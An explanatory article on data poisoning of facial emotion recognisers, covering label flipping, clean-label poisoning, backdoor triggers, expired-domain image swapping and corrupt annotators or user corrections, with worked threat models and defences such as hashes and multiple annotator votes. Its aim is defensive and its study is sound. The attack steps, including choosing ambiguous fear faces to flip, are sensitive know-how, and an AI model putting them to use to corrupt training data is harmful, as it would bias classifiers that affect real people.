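# Data poisoning of facial expression recognition: how corrupted training faces and labels bias emotion classifiers, and how to detect and limit it

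## How emotion recognisers learn from labelled faces, and what poisoning is

Facial expression recognition software assigns an emotion label, or a score on an emotion scale, to an image of a face. Developers train it on large collections of photographs that people have labelled, and the trained model labels new faces. Baia, Biondi and colleagues (2022), in *Lie to Me*, list marketing, driver monitoring and social network analysis among the software's uses. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, warn that a misread expression could lead to a wrong mental health diagnosis.

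Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoned emotion recogniser might label frightened faces as surprised, or label anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as happy. "Emotion poisoning" is a convenient but not an established name for such attacks, which researchers usually discuss under data poisoning, label flipping and backdoors. Most of their experiments use general image classifiers, and few published studies attack facial emotion recognisers directly.

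### From a photograph to an emotion

In a snapshot of a startled woman at a party, a face detector first finds the rectangle that contains her face. Landmark software then locates points such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and a geometric transformation shifts and scales the crop until those points sit in standard positions. Li, Deng and Du (2017), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, call this stage face acquisition. Feature extraction and classification follow it. Some systems also correct the lighting, a step that *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) includes in its standard pipeline. The processed image can be very small. One widely used dataset stores each face as 48 by 48 grey pixels.

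The cropped face goes into an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, or features. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used ten convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image, followed by two layers of 1,024 units each. Li and colleagues took 2,000 features per face from the last layer before the classifier. A single feature may not match anything a person could name, such as a raised eyebrow, because training only has to produce similar features for faces with the same label. Many developers start from an encoder that someone else has trained. For example, Baia and colleagues took MobileNetV2, a compact network trained on general photographs, replaced its last layer and adapted it to faces.

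The classifier computes one score per emotion. If $z$ is the feature list, the score for emotion $k$ is $s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where the weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$ are numbers fixed during training. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive values that add up to one:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the woman's face scores 2.5 for surprise, 2.0 for fear and 0 for each of five other emotions. Softmax converts these scores to 0.50 for surprise, 0.30 for fear and 0.04 for each of the others, and the system outputs "surprise", the label with the highest value. These values are usually called probabilities, but they describe the model's scores, not the woman's state of mind, and a model can give a wrong label a value of 0.99.

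### What the labels do during training

Training adjusts the weights of the classifier, and usually those of the encoder, to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Barsoum and colleagues write it, for $N$ training faces, as

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_k^i \log q_k^i$$

where $p_k^i$ is the label of face $i$. With an ordinary single label, $p$ is 1 for the labelled emotion and 0 for all the rest, so each face contributes the negative logarithm of the value that the model gave to its label. The startled woman contributes 0.70 if her label is surprise, 1.20 if it is fear and 3.20 if it is happiness.

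The loss changes with each score at the rate $q_k - p_k$, so if her label is fear, one training step raises the fear score in proportion to 0.70 and lowers the surprise score in proportion to 0.50. The formula is the same whether the label is right or wrong, and whether it came from a careful annotator, a tired one or an attacker.

After many such steps the model has a decision boundary between each pair of emotions: the set of inputs at which it is undecided between the two. For fear and surprise the boundary lies where the two scores are equal,

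$$(w_{\text{fear}} - w_{\text{surprise}})\cdot z + (b_{\text{fear}} - b_{\text{surprise}}) = 0$$

The decision boundary is flat in feature space but highly irregular in pixel space. A small shift in the boundary changes the predicted label of faces near it, but not of a face far from it, such as a broad grin.

### Three datasets and their class counts

Most datasets use seven classes: neutral, plus the six on the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise). Some add contempt as an eighth. Three collections of web photographs appear throughout the research.

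RAF-DB holds 29,672 images from Flickr. Li and colleagues recruited 315 students and university staff, trained them for an hour and collected about 40 independent labels per face. Researchers mostly use the 15,339 images with one dominant emotion. FER2013 holds 35,887 small greyscale images. Its makers gathered them through Google image search, and human labellers then filtered them. For *AffectNet*, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) ran 1,250 emotion-related queries in six languages on three search engines and kept more than a million images with faces. Twelve trained annotators labelled about 450,000 of them. AffectNet also includes scores for valence (how negative or positive an expression is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is).

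All three datasets remain in use. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) selected them for a study of bias, partly for their popularity, and *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) trains on the standard RAF-DB split. The table gives the number of images per class. The RAF-DB counts come from *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in the Wild* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2019), and their sums match the class totals in the original RAF-DB paper. The FER2013 counts come from *Facial Expression Recognition using Deep Learning* (2020), and the AffectNet counts come from Mollahosseini and colleagues.

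| Emotion | RAF-DB, training | RAF-DB, test | FER2013, all images | AffectNet, hand-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 4,772 | 1,185 | 8,989 | 146,198 |
| Neutral | 2,524 | 680 | 6,198 | 80,276 |
| Sadness | 1,982 | 478 | 6,077 | 29,487 |
| Surprise | 1,290 | 329 | 4,002 | 16,288 |
| Disgust | 717 | 160 | 547 | 5,264 |
| Anger | 705 | 162 | 4,953 | 28,130 |
| Fear | 281 | 74 | 5,121 | 8,191 |
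| Contempt | – | – | – | 5,135 |
| Total | 12,271 | 3,068 | 35,887 | 318,969 |

The AffectNet column leaves out images that annotators marked as "none", "uncertain" or "non-face". Later papers use a smaller portion of AffectNet. *Emotion Separation and Recognition from a Facial Expression* (2022), for example, lists 283,901 training and 3,500 test images for seven classes.

Happy faces make up 39% of the RAF-DB training set, and fearful faces 2.3%. Mollahosseini and colleagues suggest that happy faces are generally more common because people tend to publish cheerful pictures of themselves. The imbalance matters for defence because a few dozen images can make up a substantial part of what a recogniser learns about fear.

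### Labels that people dispute without any attacker

Wrong or disputed labels that arise without an attacker are called label noise, and facial emotion data contain a lot of it. Mollahosseini and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 36,000 AffectNet images. The annotators agreed on 60.7% of them, although the eleven options included "none", "uncertain" and "non-face", so the figure does not measure agreement about emotions alone. Agreement also varied by class. When one annotator chose happiness, the other agreed 79.6% of the time, but when one chose fear, the other chose fear in 61.1% of cases and surprise in 15.3%. Disgust and anger overlapped to a similar degree.

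Every AffectNet image outside this double-labelled set had a single annotator. When the two annotators of an image disagreed, Mollahosseini and colleagues kept the label that matched the emotion in the original search query. If neither label matched, they picked one of the two at random. By their figures, they picked the label at random for roughly 28% of the double-labelled set.

Annotators also disagree when they rate emotion on scales. Across all the double-labelled images, their valence scores correlated at 0.82 but their arousal scores at only 0.57. *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021), a later re-annotation, also found very high agreement on valence and medium agreement on arousal.

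The evidence on FER2013 is more mixed. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), the report that introduced the dataset, put human accuracy at 65%, plus or minus 5 points, and concluded that any label errors did not make the task much harder for a person. The annotators for *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) matched the official label only 58.2% of the time. Barsoum and colleagues had ten people relabel every image to create FER+. They treated the majority label from all ten as an approximation of the truth and measured how often a smaller group's majority matched it. Three people matched it for 46% of images, five for about 67% and seven for more than 80%. Some of the shortfall with three people may come from three-way splits, which have no majority.

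FER2013 has 5,121 images labelled "fear". FER+ has 724, after Lian and colleagues dropped every face on which fewer than half the votes agreed. They dropped 2,215 images in total, so even if all of those had been fear images, at least 2,182 others had their label changed from "fear" to a different emotion. These changes came from ten ordinary people relabelling the faces, not from an attack.

One explanation is that many faces show more than one emotion. In RAF-DB, compound expressions are images in which two emotions stood out in the votes, and about 14% of them are "fearfully surprised". *AffectNet+* (2024) notes that reported agreement between annotators is usually below 68% and proposes soft labels, which give a face several emotions with different degrees of confidence. Soft labels work in the cross-entropy formula unchanged, because $p$ can hold fractions.

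Models learn the conventions of whoever labelled their training set. Jamróz and colleagues trained three leading recognisers on AffectNet, RAF-DB and a third web collection, ExpW, and tested each model on all three. The best recogniser, POSTER++, reached 92% accuracy when trained and tested on RAF-DB, but the same trained model reached only 49% on AffectNet, where it confused surprise and fear most often. Jamróz and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in labelling, but the photographs also differ, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop labelling explains. Class imbalance doesn't fully explain it either, because the macro F1 score, which counts every emotion equally, fell from 0.87 to 0.47. An unpoisoned recogniser can therefore lose 43 points of accuracy when tested on another dataset, so a poor result on outside data is weak evidence of tampering.

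### Poisoning and evasion

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering deep learning in general, separates attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens before or during training and changes the model, which can then misclassify unaltered photographs. Evasion happens after training and alters the input image while leaving the model unchanged.

The filter attack by Baia and colleagues, an example of evasion on facial emotion data, was meant to protect people from unwanted emotion tracking. They tested it on a finished AffectNet classifier with 80 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, ten for each of eight classes. For each image, a search algorithm tried sequences of Instagram-style filters and adjusted their strength, using the classifier's outputs but not its weights. Sequences of three, four and five filters changed the predicted emotion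 in 91%, 94% and 96% of the images, with surprise mostly changing to fear.

The filtered pictures look like ordinary filtered pictures, but they do not closely resemble the originals. Few scored above 0.3 on a similarity index where 1 means identical and anything above 0.99 generally counts as indistinguishable. Removing the filters makes the classifier correct again, but a poisoned model stays faulty until someone retrains or repairs it.

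Three forms of poisoning recur in the literature.

- **Label flipping** leaves the images alone and changes their labels, for instance from fear to surprise. The false labels enter the loss directly and can shift the boundary between the two emotions.
- **Clean-label poisoning** alters images slightly while their labels still look correct to a person. In one common version, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe for image classifiers generally, the attacker changes training images until their features lie close to those of a chosen target, so that the model gives the target their label.
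- **A backdoor** is a trained-in response that makes the model give a chosen answer when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or a facial feature, and the attacker needs it twice: in the training data and later in front of the finished model.

### Four measures

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test images that the model labels correctly. Most papers report it first, but when classes differ in size, a large loss of accuracy on a small class barely changes it. For example, the RAF-DB test set contains 74 fear images. If an attack makes a model mislabel 37 that it used to get right, clean accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points, which a developer might attribute to an unlucky training run.

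Recall per emotion is the share of test images with a given label that the model assigns to that label. In the same example, recall for fear falls by 50 points. For this reason, Li and colleagues replaced plain accuracy on RAF-DB with the average of the seven recalls. One of their early classifiers scored 77.3% on accuracy and 65.1% on average recall. Recall is a coarse measure for small classes. Each fear image in the RAF-DB test set accounts for 1.4 points of recall, so a change of two or three points means little.

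Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test images that receive the attacker's chosen label. Baia and colleagues count any change of label as a success, so their rates are not comparable with rates under this stricter definition. The rate also needs to be compared with how often a clean model makes the same error. The best network that Barsoum and colleagues trained on FER+ labelled 29% of fear images as surprise with no attacker involved, so an attack meant to cause that error would appear to succeed 29% of the time even if it had no effect.

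The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or added. It is hard to interpret without knowing which set of examples it is a share of. For example, 28 relabelled fear images are 10% of the fear class in the RAF-DB training set but 0.23% of the whole training set. If the attacker adds images instead of changing existing ones, the total has to include the added images.

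## Finding where an attacker could reach the training data

Several parties usually handle the training data for an emotion recogniser. A scraper collects photographs, annotators label them, someone packages the labelled images for download, and a developer combines them with an encoder from another source. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, trace the weak points of neural networks in general through this life cycle. A developer can map one product's exposure in four steps.

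1. List every source of images, labels and model weights, including software that filters images or labels them automatically.
2. Write down who can change each source, and whether they can change images, labels or both.
3. Estimate the largest number of examples one person could change. Divide it by the size of the whole training set, then by the size of the smallest emotion class that person could reach.
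4. Name the record that would reveal the change, and check that someone keeps it.

### Faces scraped from the web

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker can leave images on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them. Anyone who can publish a photograph online can try this. ExpW's 91,793 faces came from a search engine, as did the images in AffectNet and FER2013, according to the survey *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018).

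The attacker controls the image but usually not the label. AffectNet is a partial exception because some disagreements between annotators were resolved using the search query that found the image, which an attacker could influence through the text around the picture. For *EmotioNet* (2016), Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues downloaded a million images using emotion keywords and had an algorithm label most of them, so a strange picture could be labeled without anyone looking at it.

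Most scraped images never reach a training set. Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2024) collected 1,041,105 images for *FindingEmo*, a dataset of whole scenes with several people rather than cropped faces, and ended up with annotations for 27,394, or one in 38. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 50 images in the dataset would need the scraper to pick up about 1,900. However, joyful scenes were so common that Mertens and colleagues began to favour images for which a model predicted a rarer emotion, which gave pictures of rare emotions a better chance of inclusion.

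If a dataset's builders record each image's web address, search query, download date and, where possible, uploader, they can notice when dozens of fearful faces come from one new account or website.

### Links whose pictures can change

Some datasets contain web addresses and labels instead of pictures, often for copyright reasons. Each user downloads the pictures, perhaps years after the annotators saw them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call an attack that exploits this delay split-view poisoning. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and choose which picture appears at each old address. The attacker cannot edit the labels, but putting a surprised face at an address labelled "fear" has much the same effect as label flipping.

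In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. In a simulated attack on a local copy, they replaced 1,000 images and made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. That model matched images to text, so the 60% rate does not apply to an emotion classifier. The 0.01% share does not apply either, because in a dataset the size of FindingEmo it would be about three images.

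Three of the ten datasets contain faces labelled by identity, and they are a closer comparison.

| Dataset and release year | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Hashes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | yes |
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | yes |
| VGG Face, 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | no |

For $1,000, an attacker could have bought expired domains that once hosted about 600 of FaceScrub's pictures. People still use these old lists of image links. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, logged the requests that arrived, and counted at least seven downloads of FaceScrub a month.

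At least two emotion datasets consist of links to images. FindingEmo lists the addresses of 25,869 images found through a general web search. Google's Facial Expression Comparison dataset (FEC), in which annotators compared expressions across sets of three faces, lists addresses on the photo site Flickr. In *Google FEC*, Harvey and LaPlace (2021) traced 87,517 of the dataset's photographs to 45,382 Flickr accounts. Buying expired domains would be little use against FEC because Flickr hosts all the photographs. An attacker would need to take over individual accounts, which hold an average of about two of the traced photographs each.

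Other emotion datasets are distributed as files, which avoids the problem of changing links, but a developer still has to verify the files. *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020) notes that FER2013 can be downloaded from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Affectiva, an emotion-recognition company, sends its AM-FED videos to applicants who sign a licence.

The remedy for linked images is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact bytes of a file. The maintainer publishes the hash of each picture as the annotators saw it. Anyone who downloads a picture computes its hash again and discards the picture if the two hashes differ. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes of a standard type, SHA-256. Harvey and LaPlace list no hash among FEC's data fields.

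Hashes protect a downloaded dataset only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub supply hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one script per dataset could verify them. A strict check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a captioned web collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would have discarded 62% of the available images.

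Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, so they would keep many of these images, but an attacker can design a harmful picture that still matches. Having people relabel every picture that fails the strict check is a safer way to keep scarce images of fear or disgust. Relabeling catches swapped faces, though not subtle alterations. FindingEmo lists more than one address for about 10,000 images, which allows another check. If one address returns a different picture from the others, a person should look at it.

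Carlini and colleagues also studied collections that are copied on a predictable schedule. They estimated that an attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles just before the regular snapshot, too late for editors to remove them. They suggest copying pages in random order, or holding the copy back until moderators have had time to review it. A team that regularly scrapes faces from the same sites could use either defense.

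### Annotators

An annotator controls labels but not images, and how many labels one person can change depends on how the project divides the work. Mertens and colleagues hired 655 people online and paid each £10 to label 50 images. Each public image has one annotation, so a dishonest participant could corrupt at most 0.19% of the public set. But if that person labelled all 50 images "surprise", those images would make up about 5% of the surprise class, which has only 888 images.

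If AffectNet's twelve annotators shared the work equally, each labelled about 37,500 images, or 8% of the hand-labelled set, and no one else labelled most of those images. In RAF-DB, each annotator supplied only one of about 40 votes on a face. Collecting several votes per image therefore limits the harm a malicious annotator can do more reliably than using a small, well-trained team.

Annotators for FindingEmo labelled five unambiguous control images, and those who matched at least 80% of the reference answers were automatically accepted. This check catches careless work, but someone who mislabels only one pair of emotions could still pass. It is better to store an annotator identifier with every label and collect second opinions on a random sample. FEC includes these identifiers, so a user can find everything one person labelled.

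Staff who manage the data can often change both images and labels. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) gives the example of a face-recognition badge system, where an insider could easily add from a few to a few dozen poisoned samples.

### Corrections sent back by users

An app that asks users "Did we get this right?" and retrains on their answers lets them supply both the image and the label. *Federated Learning, Mobile Emotion Recognition, and Client-Side Data Quality* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, notes that few studies examine how to validate user-generated labels before retraining, and warns that some devices may supply adversarial labels. Bad labels are harder to catch under federated learning because the server never sees the faces.

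The share of the training data an attacker could reach depends mostly on how many corrections one account can send and how many accounts one person can open. The app should log the account, the time, the model's original answer and the user's correction. Counting corrections by account and emotion pair would then show whether one account keeps changing "fear" to "surprise".

### Bought datasets and downloaded encoders

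In *Multi-label Learning with Missing Values using Combined Facial Action Unit Datasets*, Pahl, Rieger and Seuss (2020) merged six datasets to train a detector of facial movements such as a lowered brow, and named driver monitoring as a possible use. One dataset, BP4D, supplied 366,954 of the 747,585 images, so anyone who could alter BP4D could reach 49% of the collection. The researchers checked the annotation files by hand for obvious errors, but this check would probably miss a careful change to a few hundred labels.

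They also started from a downloaded encoder, VGG16, already trained on general photographs. Every face passes through the encoder, so someone who publishes or re-uploads one could plant a backdoor in it without access to the emotion data. Even a perfect inspection of the images and labels could fail to reveal it.

The developer should record the source, version and hash of each dataset and encoder. Berghoff and colleagues recommend cryptographic protection during transfer, but caution that even a trusted supplier may deliver data that is already poisoned. For public datasets, the developer can quickly check for changes by comparing class counts with the published ones. A copy of FER2013 with 4,900 fear images instead of 5,121 has changed, but matching counts don't rule out equal numbers of labels swapped between classes.

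### Have such attacks happened?

None of the studies discussed here documents a real attack on the training data of a facial emotion recogniser. In *Explainable Label-flipping Attacks on Human Emotion Assessment System*, Zhang, Al Hammadi and colleagues (2023) successfully flipped emotion labels, but in an experiment on brain-wave recordings. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had bought domains to poison Conceptual Captions or LAION-400M and found none.

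Many people alter the photographs of themselves that they put online. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 500,000 downloads of Fawkes, a tool that changes photographs so that face recognition systems trained on them misidentify the person. The paper tests identity recognition, so it does not show whether these photographs also disrupt emotion recognisers. The absence of reported attacks on emotion data is only weak evidence that none have occurred, since a successful attack could easily be mistaken for ordinary label noise.

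### Four questions about the attacker

The map shows what an attacker could reach. A threat model adds what a particular attacker wants and is able to do, and four questions cover most of it.

**What is the attacker's goal?** An attacker may want to cause general damage, confusion between two emotions, or errors for one person or demographic group. The goal determines what the amount of poisoned data should be compared with. For an attack on fear, that is the number of fear images, and for an attack on older women's expressions, it is the number of older women in the data.

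The attacker in the expired-domain study needed to know only the published list of addresses. A developer should assume that outsiders know every public dataset and encoder in the product, and that insiders also know the quality checks.

**What access does the attacker have?** The answer is one or more of the routes above, with control of images, labels or both.

**What is the attacker's budget?** An attacker needs money to buy domains, but submitting false corrections depends more on time and user accounts. An attacker who is already a paid annotator needs no money.

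### Two worked examples

Suppose a company builds a driver-monitoring product from 200,000 images bought from one vendor, 4,000 of them labelled "fear". The vendor filmed paid drivers, and ten annotators each labelled an equal share of the images, with one label per image. The company also uses a public encoder. The figures for this example and the phone app below are invented.

| Route | Who could use it | Control | Plausible reach | Record |
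|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped faces | Web users, if the vendor added web images | Images | None if the contract excludes them | Source of each image |
| Linked images | Nobody, if the vendor delivers files | None | None | Delivery format |
| Annotators | Any of the ten | Labels | 10% of all images, about 400 of them fear | Annotator identifiers, second labels |
| User returns | Drivers, if the company later retrains on their footage | Images | None at launch | Footage log |
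| Bought data and encoder | Vendor staff, encoder publisher | Images and labels, or model weights | Up to all the data, or every face through the encoder | Signed hashes, versions |

The most worrying attacker here is an insider at the vendor who wants the classifier to confuse fear with another emotion. This person knows the labelling process and needs almost no money. The company should ask for annotator identifiers and pay for independent second labels on the fear images, since there are only 4,000 and it can afford to check them all.

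The phone app trains on a stored copy of the RAF-DB training set plus 5,000 user corrections, 17,271 images in total. Of these, 400 are labeled "fear", with 281 from RAF-DB and 119 from users. One account sent 40 of the 119 user corrections.

| Route | Who could use it | Control | Plausible reach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped faces | Flickr users whose photographs entered RAF-DB | Images | Few images, fixed since collection | Original image source |
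| Linked images | Nobody, because the app uses stored files | None | None | File hashes |
| Annotators | Any of RAF-DB's 315 | Labels | One of about 40 votes per face | Individual votes |
| User returns | Any account holder | Images and labels | 10% of fear images, 0.23% of all images | Account, time, old and new labels |
| Downloaded data and encoder | Whoever hosts the copy, encoder publisher | Images and labels, or model weights | Up to all of RAF-DB, or every face through the encoder | Class counts, hashes, versions |

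The app's most likely attacker is an outsider who can see the model's answers and easily open accounts. A limit of five corrections per account per month would force that person to use eight accounts to send the same 40 images. The limit helps only if opening an account takes some effort, such as verifying a phone number.

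## How wrong labels move the boundary between two emotions

The harm from label flipping depends heavily on which labels change. Thousands of random errors can leave a large image classifier's accuracy almost unchanged, but in theory changing about a hundred labels from "fear" to "surprise" could make an emotion recogniser miss many frightened faces.

### The shift for two emotions

For faces that show either fear or surprise, let $p$ be the true probability that a face with a given appearance shows fear. Faces that look alike can show different emotions, so $p$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An ideal learner, with unlimited data and no limit on the patterns it can represent, estimates $p$ exactly and predicts fear when $p$ is above 0.5.

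Now an attacker picks a fraction $r$ of the fear images at random and relabels them "surprise". Only a share $1-r$ of the fear images keep their label, so the learner finds the label "fear" on faces of this appearance with probability

$$p' = (1-r)\,p$$

It still answers "fear" when its estimate is above 0.5, but that estimate is now $p'$. Setting $(1-r)p = 0.5$ gives the true probability at which the answer changes:

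$$p^* = \frac{1}{2(1-r)}$$

If an attacker relabels 112 of the 281 fear images in the RAF-DB training set as surprise, $r$ is 0.40 and the boundary moves from 0.5 to about 0.83. For a face with a 70% chance of showing fear, the learner's estimate drops to 0.42, so the face is now classified as surprise instead of fear. For a face with a 90% chance, the estimate drops to 0.54, and the face is still classified as fear.

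| Fear images relabelled | Share of fear class | Share of training set | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | 0.23% | 0.56 |
| 56 | 20% | 0.46% | 0.62 |
| 84 | 30% | 0.68% | 0.71 |
| 112 | 40% | 0.91% | 0.83 |
| 141 | 50% | 1.15% | none |

The boundary moves slowly at first and then faster. Once more than half the fear images are labeled "surprise", even the most obvious fear face is more likely to have that label than "fear", so the ideal learner never predicts "fear".

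Class size also matters because $p$ depends on how common the two emotions are. RAF-DB has 1,290 surprise images for training, so a face whose appearance is equally typical of both classes has a $p$ of 0.18. Before the attack, the learner predicts "fear" only if an appearance is at least 4.6 times as common among fear images as among surprise images. After 112 flips, that ratio has to be about 23. Giving rare classes extra weight in training changes these figures.

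### Why real networks behave differently

The derivation assumes that the attacker picks fear images regardless of what they look like. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls this static label flipping and treats it as equivalent to label noise with a fixed rate for each class. The derivation also ignores the other five emotions and assumes that the learner recovers the true probabilities, which no network can do from 281 fear images.

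A large network can also memorise every training label, including the wrong ones, and this can affect how it classifies new images. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after labelling 30% of the cats "object". They trained it until it fit every training label. The network then called roughly 30% of the cats in the test set objects, while its answers for other animals hardly changed. An ideal learner would have ignored the wrong labels, because 70% of the training cats still had the right one.

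In a second test, they relabelled between 0 and 100% of the images in one of the ten classes as another class. The network's error rate rose roughly in step with the share of wrong labels, whereas an ideal learner would switch abruptly to the wrong label at 50%. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a similar result for a much simpler classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. If 40% of fear images are mislabelled, the closest match to a new fear face has about a 40% chance of being mislabelled.

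On RAF-DB, the ideal learner would misclassify only ambiguous fear faces, those with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.83, while a network that memorises its labels would also misclassify some obvious ones. This network would be more vulnerable than the ideal learner to a small attack, since 10% wrong labels would make it misclassify about 10% of the fear faces, but 50% wrong labels wouldn't make it misclassify the whole class.

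This prediction holds only if the network can tell the affected class apart from the others and trains until it fits the wrong labels. With so few fear images, a face encoder may not learn to recognize fear well. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, the 30% pattern did not appear.

### Random flips in both directions

Suppose the attacker flips a share $r$ of the fear labels to surprise and the same share of surprise labels to fear. A face that would have been labeled "fear" with probability $p$ now gets that label with probability $(1-r)p + r(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ this is still 0.5, so the boundary doesn't move as long as $r$ is below one half. With seven emotions and wrong labels spread evenly over the other six, the correct label remains the most common until the attacker has flipped six of every seven labels.

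Wrong labels make real classifiers less accurate, but often by less than the share of wrong labels suggests. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, trained a network on about 933,000 faces to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. Its accuracy on clean data was 0.96. They then flipped random labels in both directions. Accuracy fell by 0.04 when about a quarter of the labels were wrong, and by 0.07 at 37.5%. At 50%, the network classified every face as real. Cao and Gong conclude that an attacker would need to flip a large share of the labels, for example more than 40%.

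They suspect that redundancy protected the detector. Its training faces were video frames, so a face with a flipped label probably had many near-copies with correct ones. A set of 281 fear photographs has much less redundancy. Cao and Gong also kept the version of the network that did best on a separate validation set, which limits memorisation and may have helped.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran a smaller comparison on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained three classical models on 8,000 images from each dataset and tested them on 2,000. In one experiment, they replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to some training images and labelling those images class 0.

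| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with 20% random flips | Accuracy with 5% backdoor | Attack success rate with 5% backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 96.7% |
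| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 70.7% | 76.2% | 99.3% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 99.2% |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, barely changed when a fifth of its labels were wrong. The two linear models lost between 5 and 7 points. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences of half a point mean little. They did not test a neural network.

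The backdoor results in both studies show that resistance to random label flips poorly predicts resistance to other poisoning. Cao and Gong added a chessboard pattern covering 0.1% of the image to 5% of their training faces and labelled all of those faces "real". The detector then classified every fake face with the pattern as real, although five times as many random flips had caused a loss of only 0.04.

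### Why a rare emotion is still exposed

In the RAF-DB training set, 40% of the fear images is only 112 images, so an attacker who can choose which labels to change needs only 112 flips to reach that threshold. Flipping 112 labels at random across the whole set would hit two or three fear images on average, and most of those would not become "surprise". Hitting 112 fear images by chance would take about 4,900 flips. Random flips also change some surprise labels to fear, which partly cancels the shift, while the directed attack moves the boundary in one direction only.

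Directed attacks need little technical knowledge. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who relabels aeroplanes as birds without knowing the network's design, its loss function or the rest of the training data. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reports an experiment on Fashion-MNIST in which recall on the attacked class fell by 10% when 4% of devices flipped labels. The survey adds that flipping labels between two classes is more likely to work when the encoder gives those classes similar features. Fear and surprise are plausible targets for such flips, since unpoisoned recognisers already confuse them.

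Medical images offer a closer parallel to a rare emotion. In one experiment, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) relabelled a random part of a minority disease class in retinal scans as "healthy" while retraining a network's last layers, and accuracy fell significantly.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) reports a more dramatic result for a network that identifies vehicles by sound. After 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the data, were relabelled as cars, the network called 95.7% of trucks cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. These figures need caution because the paper is a single-author preprint, and its strongest attack flips 192 truck labels although the training set holds only about 182 trucks. The 48 flips made up about 26% of the truck class, and neither the ideal learner nor one that simply memorised its training labels would be expected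 to misclassify nearly all trucks at that rate. Cars made up 84% of the recordings, which may have made the network more likely to mistake trucks for cars.

Dahme's explanation for the steady accuracy doesn't depend on those results. If an attack reduces accuracy on only one class, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share of the test set, which is 2.4% for fear in RAF-DB.

### Flips near the boundary

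An attacker who picks fear images at random wastes effort on obvious ones, which an ideal learner still labels correctly after 112 flips. The attacker can reach the same boundary by mislabeling only faces with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.83. The share of fear images to relabel at each $p$ is $1 - 1/(2p)$, which is 17% at $p = 0.6$ and rises to 40% at the new boundary. The total is therefore below 112, by an amount that depends on how many fear images are ambiguous.

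These flips are also harder to find by inspection. When a second annotator calls an ambiguous fear face "surprise", a reviewer cannot tell an honest disagreement from a false label. Collecting several independent votes per image helps more than adding one extra opinion.

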